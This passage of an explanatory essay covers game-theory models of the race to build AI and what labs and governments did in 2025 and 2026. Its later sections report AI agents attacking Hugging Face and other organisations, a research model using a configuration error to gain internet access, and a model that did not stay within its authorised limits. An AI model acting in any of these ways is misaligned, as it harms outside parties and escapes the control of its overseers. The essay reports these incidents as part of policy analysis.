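When nobody knows any team's capability, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the one case out of n in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

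s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if μ is at least en. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness causes a disaster, so it takes less care. The table applies their formulas for the chance of disaster, with an enmity of 1.

| Each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 3 | 5 teams, μ = 3 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
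| Only its own | 15% | 50% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's | 30% | 54% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

When capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk because the leader's average advantage over the second team, μ/(n + 1), shrinks as n grows. This average assumes that capabilities are drawn at random. If there are already five developers with known capabilities, a newcomer just behind the leader could raise the risk a great deal, but one that ranks third would not affect it.

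Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that the teams are safest when they know least. However, if enmity and μ are both low, teams can be safer when they know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. The result depends on each team choosing its safety level once. A team can use what it learns to decide how much safety to give up, but not to reward a careful rival or punish a careless one.

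### When two companies would both be careful

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when a company would accept the cost of being careful. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They consider two companies that can each cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. Let a company's payoff be a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. If it thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

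pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Cooperation therefore becomes more attractive with more trust (a higher p), a larger gain from mutual cooperation (a), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (b), a smaller gain from exploiting the other developer's caution (c), and a worse outcome when both defect (d).

Suppose a company gets 10 if both companies cooperate (a), 0 if it cooperates and the other defects (b), 8 if it defects and the other cooperates (c), and 4 if both defect (d). It should cooperate if it is more than two thirds sure that the other will. If fines for unsafe products reduce c to 2, it only needs to be more than one third sure. But if c is 12, the company does better by defecting whatever the other does. Askell and colleagues expected close competitors to find cooperation harder, since a company that is almost level with its rival gains more by cutting corners.

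They noted that trust can also backfire. In a game of chicken, a company that becomes more confident that its rival will be careful has less reason to be careful itself.

Askell and colleagues acknowledged that they treated cooperation as all or nothing, and assumed that companies defect deliberately and understand each other's actions perfectly. They also assumed at least a moderate advantage to being first, which may not exist. But they thought a single-round game probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build trust and retaliate.

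### One lab, the leader or everyone

The effect of one developer's restraint depends on how the developers' choices combine into a shared risk. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models several identical labs whose risks add up. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab would destroy what all of them have at stake.

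Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the total hazard, and r the monthly discount rate. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would add the month whenever V is at least r. A lab deciding for itself adds it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's model uses the number of labs (N), the prize's share of everything at stake (π), and how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds (κ). A lab deciding alone counts only its own share of the hazard, and waiting gives its rivals a better chance at the prize. In Gan's main scenario, with three labs, a month of delay must reduce the hazard by 0.25 percentage points to be worthwhile under a common rule, but by 8.3 points for a lab deciding alone.

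The three labs then take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing labs and 81 percent with four. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ to make the labs race at that speed, so the model isn't independent evidence that competition for the prize would make real labs race that fast.

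If one of the three labs slowed to the common rule's pace and the others carried on as before, Gan's formula would give a 61 percent chance of catastrophe. If two slowed, the chance would be 39 percent. Each additional lab that slows therefore reduces the risk by more than the one before, as with an accelerating production function.

The other labs might change their speed in response, though. When one of N labs slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up if the prize is smaller. That multiple is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 15 for five, so rivals are less likely to follow one lab's slowdown as the number of labs grows.

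Gan found that devoting more computing power to safety can also lead labs to race faster. If every lab had to devote 25 percent to safety instead of 5, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent, because the labs would also do more capability research.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead assume that only the most advanced AI creates risk. Two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, and can pause and restart. Safety research raises the safe level of capability at a constant speed g, where the firms' top speed is 1. If the more advanced firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the firms are equally advanced, one firm's pause does not reduce the risk if the other keeps going. Restraint is therefore a weakest-effort good, because the less restrained firm determines the risk to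 both.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety increases its speed by 1 − g. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If only one races, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. These two values are the thresholds between the model's possible outcomes. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1.

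| Effective hazard of racing | Lasting joint restraint | Permanent racing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| 0.5 to 1 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 1 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |

Between 0.5 and 1, both firms prefer joint restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead gets 0.345 by racing and 0.340 by slowing down for a rival that will never slow. If the rival is also willing to show restraint, the leader has to move first, giving up its lead by holding back at the safety threshold until the rival catches up. The two then advance together. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing instead.

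### Whether a worse disaster deters racing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, more danger encourages restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that two identical players race no matter how large the disaster would be, if almost all of the prize goes to the winner.

An example shows how both conclusions can be right. Two equally capable states each choose whether to race or proceed slowly and safely. If a state wins by racing, there is a 15 percent chance that it causes a disaster. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a disaster reduces each state's payoff by C. A state that races against a careful rival is certain to win. The table shows one state's average payoff.

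| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State is careful | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C |

If the rival is careful, the state does better by being careful too once C is greater than about 2.3, so a terrible enough disaster can make mutual restraint stable. If the rival races, the state faces the same risk of disaster either way, so racing is better by 0.425 whatever the value of C.

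Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a similar choice but make the two states unequal. Their paper is a preprint that has not been through peer review, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence. They call the careful option a pause, but a state that pauses gives up speed and can still win. They found four possible patterns:

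- Both states pause in their own interest, because a disaster would cost so much.
- Both race, most often when they are nearly level.
- Either both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other.
- The leader pauses and the weaker state races.

The last pattern occurs when the leader is likely to win anyway and fears a disaster, while the weaker state sees a small chance of overtaking it and fears a disaster less. It resembles Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small, except that the weaker state can undo the leader's work as well as rely on it. Roussel and colleagues also found that restraint becomes easier when the winner gains less of an advantage over the loser.

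They find more room for restraint than Armstrong and colleagues do, partly because they allow a disaster to be far worse than losing the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model, losing to a hated rival can be as bad as a disaster.

In other models, including the one in *To regulate or not* (2019), only a developer that ignores safety procedures bears the risk of doing so. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which a company advances by 1 in each round if it is safe and by 1.5 if it is unsafe. The race lasts nine rounds on average. When it ends, an unsafe company may lose everything it has earned, but its rival keeps its earnings.

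Private risk removes the free rider problem, because a careful company protects itself whatever the others do. In the two-state example, if a disaster harmed only the state that caused it, being careful would be the better choice against any rival once C was above about 5.7. Real precautions probably fall between the two cases. A company whose product fails loses customers and may face lawsuits, but Askell and colleagues point out that much of the harm could fall on people who never bought the product, and that the harm might exceed what the company could pay.

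### Whether rivals can see restraint

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can stop developing AI but can't start again. The danger comes from developing more advanced AI rather than from using it, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither will develop past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop too. The same argument works for more than two firms, since each stop gives the remaining firms a reason to follow.

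If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain. They always do so if each has too little confidence that the other is rational enough ever to stop. Faster detection helps only at some levels of trust. It can leave each firm with little to lose by waiting for the other to stop first, which may destroy an agreement to stop early.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also let firms hide new models for a fixed period before releasing them, so a firm can build a secret lead before its rival responds. With the figures above, a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, restraint lasts only if that lead would raise the firm's later profits by no more than about 36 percent over what it would earn against an equally advanced rival. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that independent evaluators working inside the companies could shorten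 the period of secrecy.

Information therefore helps in these models but usually does harm in the one by Armstrong and colleagues, partly because the developers learn different things. A team that knows a rival's capability can tell how close the race is, while a team that knows a rival has stopped has a reason to stop too. Another reason is that Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they learn about each other's conduct.

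Gan considers a more extreme form of openness, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace set by the common rule. But if labs keep some research private or publish it late, they again have a reason to race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes an intermediary that would arrange deals to share computing power and data between labs that can't easily check on each other. The intermediary would charge a fee to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from faster progress. Labs would deal honestly because cheating would exclude them from future deals. The threat of exclusion works only while future deals are valuable, so it would probably be weakest against a lab that expected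 to win the race soon.

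## What AI laboratories and governments did in 2025 and 2026

In most race models, developers are identical or differ only in capability. Real developers also differ in wealth and computing power, and two governments can change what all of them are able to do.

### Who counts at the frontier

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto wrote in September 2026 that two American companies, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), dominated the frontier (the most capable AI models at a given time). That month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the general index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models.

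Google was soon competing strongly, although Alberto had thought other companies would struggle to catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google claims the last one ranks first on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models. In September, the research group Epoch AI listed xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts, although xAI's models did not lead the index. In critical-mass theory too, the actor with the most of one resource is not necessarily the most important.

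If one developer stopped, another could soon take its place. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The Chinese lag is also a rough guide to how far behind open-weight models are, because Chinese companies make the best of these models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei gave his estimate while arguing that a six-week delay was a real sacrifice, and short leads make that argument stronger.

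Nobody has measured how much each actor would gain from safer AI. As with the ozone layer, any one company's share of the benefit is probably tiny. Large countries such as the United States and China are better candidates for Olson's privileged member.

### Companies that slowed down alone

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

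OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its test environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

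Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei attributed the delay to security and alignment work and said no incident had caused it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for part of the lost time.

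Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level, in which case the waits would add 12 weeks in total.

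### Offers that depended on rivals

Anthropic had already made some of its restraint conditional. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to how dangerous its models are, Anthropic used to promise to pause if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that promise, and that Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model behaves the same way, because the size of its lead limits how much safety it can maintain without falling behind.

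In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses this as a pledge the company would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse. All-or-none contracts have this weakness if even one party prefers to race.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out three steps, only the first of which a company could take alone. He committed Anthropic to that step, which was to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and the third was coordination with authoritarian governments.

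By the next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had agreed that the industry should pace frontier AI development and promised evaluators the same kind of access. Musk endorsed the essay but said research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they developed (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also expressed support.

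The table compares several commitments with what had happened by early December 2026.

| Commitment | Made in | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives evaluators employee-like access | September | Six METR staff work inside the company, with some information off limits |
| OpenAI does the same | September | Four assessors sign agreements for more limited access |
| US and China set up a channel for AI incidents | September | Not yet operating in mid-November |
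| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for capability research | November | Too recent to judge |

Anthropic kept most of its promise. The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions from METR's reports but can't veto its findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought much more control over what evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

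OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI described it as fulfilling a later, weaker commitment made at the White House. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he attributes both companies' retreat from full access partly to trade secrets. More complete access makes an evaluator's work more useful, but it also means that more valuable information could leak to a rival.

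### Refusals and the White House accord

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He was therefore declining a joint limit while claiming that Meta showed restraint when its own product required it.

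On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Nvidia supplies chips to the other five companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord with four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee review the results.

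None of these layers limits the speed of development. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism and does not appear to apply to the wider AI industry, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes. No Chinese developer signed it. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

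On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI published different proposals for next steps. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed federal legislation that would limit the pace of AI development and require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. OpenAI proposed that developers agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. It suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next word in a text.

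OpenAI did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement, as Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Without a common measure, a company could claim to be below a threshold that its rivals think it has passed.

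### Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI, but not to slow its development. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. For example, the channel could help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure and each government had to judge whether the attack was deliberate. Its usefulness would depend on what the governments counted as an incident and who answered the call (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

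The channel was not yet working on 16 November, when VOA published *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The accord belongs to Pax Silica, a group the United States formally launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other materials for AI. China is not a member, and its foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groups.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Xi called for joint work on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American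 chips through data centres in other countries (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

### How many developers a slowdown needs

The size of Schelling's smallest viable coalition depends here on how long the slowdown lasts. If one American company with a three-month lead stops alone for six weeks, it loses half of that lead. If all the American companies stop together for six weeks, they keep their positions relative to one another and lose between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

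In his first essay, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By his own estimate of how far China lags, an American coalition can't delay by two years without losing its lead, unless Chinese developers slow down too. They might do so without an agreement if they rely on copying American advances. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead leaves time for a longer slowdown than Amodei does, partly because he doubts that China would go on to push the frontier very far.

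Amodei wants to hold China back with export controls while seeking its cooperation. Effective controls would let an American coalition last longer without China, but may make China less willing to join. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called his proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance.

The US government is unusually able to block an agreement. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without its support, because competition law restricts what rivals can agree on. The White House is therefore nearly indispensable to an explicit American agreement on pace, though any company can still delay its own model. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, but they would need a two-thirds majority in each to override a presidential veto.

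### Whether restraint spread

Counting supporters would have been misleading in September. Within days of Amodei's first essay, the heads of four of the five American developers had backed pacing in some form, and by the end of the month all five had signed the White House accord. This could resemble tipping in a crowd with participation thresholds, but Musk supported the idea while expecting research to continue, and the accord required no company to slow down.

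Outside evaluation spread faster than delay, probably because companies give up less by agreeing to it. Altman matched Anthropic's promise almost immediately, which fits an assurance game. The later dispute over access fits less well, because a company could get credit for matching the promise while delivering less.

No developer had announced a matching delay by early December, but only a few days had passed since the announcement. OpenAI had already paused in August and September for its own reasons. Google kept releasing models, but this is not evidence that Anthropic's restraint encouraged it, since Google would have started work on those models months earlier. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, so rivals knew about it before Amodei's second essay.

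Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted more visible delays than the companies trailing them, as Olson's "exploitation" of the great by the small would predict. But the security incidents both had suffered could also explain their delays, and a rival might have delayed a model without announcing it. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026).

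### Restraint that also served the company

OpenAI clearly benefited from its pauses. It needed to regain control of agents that were attacking other organisations, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. More incidents would have meant lost customers, lawsuits and closer attention from regulators. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also kept OpenAI from selling a product that did not reliably follow its limits. These decisions may have protected the public too, but a careful company that cared only about its own profits would also have had reason to make them.

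Anthropic's delay served several purposes. Part of the work is to prevent theft of the next model's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Stolen weights could help criminals and could give a rival years of expensive research for free. The alignment work, which tries to make models act as their developers intend, protects more people outside the company than the security work does.

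The timing of Amodei's call for a slowdown invites suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when he first made it. The company raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, and Amodei published his second essay 11 days after trading began. Tech Trenches notes that the only evidence for the original training date comes from Anthropic's own documents, and that the company launched its main products on schedule before the share sale.

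Anthropic's share price rose by 7 or 8 percent on the morning of the essay. The rise is weak evidence that investors expected the delay to be profitable, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day. Investors already knew about part of the delay from the prospectus, in which the company warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. A false statement in the prospectus would expose the company to legal action, so it is fairly likely that the delay was real.

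The best evidence of a sacrifice is Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. Most of the people the delay protected from misuse would not have been Anthropic's customers. However, he made the claim months later, and outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was voluntary.

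### Whether slower development is an exclusive good

A lead in AI is close to an exclusive good, because only one company can be first and customers can move to a better model. If Anthropic delays for six weeks and Google does not, Google may win contracts that would otherwise have gone to Anthropic. Like a cartel member, Anthropic then has a reason to want every competitor bound by the same limit.

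A common limit could also protect the leaders from newcomers. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that large laboratories can afford many lawyers and would help write the rules. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer and competition regulator, has warned companies against using safety concerns to obtain an anti-competitive "moat". Outside audits and embedded evaluators could easily take up a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of Anthropic's.

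But safety itself is an inclusive good. If a slowdown prevents a disaster, the protection that rivals receive takes nothing away from the companies that joined. A delay can also give customers a safer product, whereas a cartel raises prices by withholding something its customers want. Participants in a slowdown have a reason to share safety research with outsiders, while a cartel gains nothing by helping outsiders produce more.

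Amodei's proposed waiting period is also poorly suited to preserving a leader's position. A developer that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build the next one, and a company close behind could use that time to catch up. The rule would protect the leader less than a licence that newcomers struggled to obtain, though Amodei's proposals for testing and audits might still burden newcomers.

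Slower development therefore combines an inclusive good, time to make AI safer, with competition for an exclusive one, the lead. A company that slows alone loses ground to its rivals. If every company slows equally, much of that disadvantage disappears, so both a company that wants a safer industry and one that wants to secure its position have reason to ask for a common rule. Their motives are easier to tell apart when rivals refuse and slowing down still means losing ground. In January, if Anthropic is not satisfied with its security, it will have to choose whether to keep Amodei's promise to extend the delay. METR's staff inside the company may be able to see whether it does.
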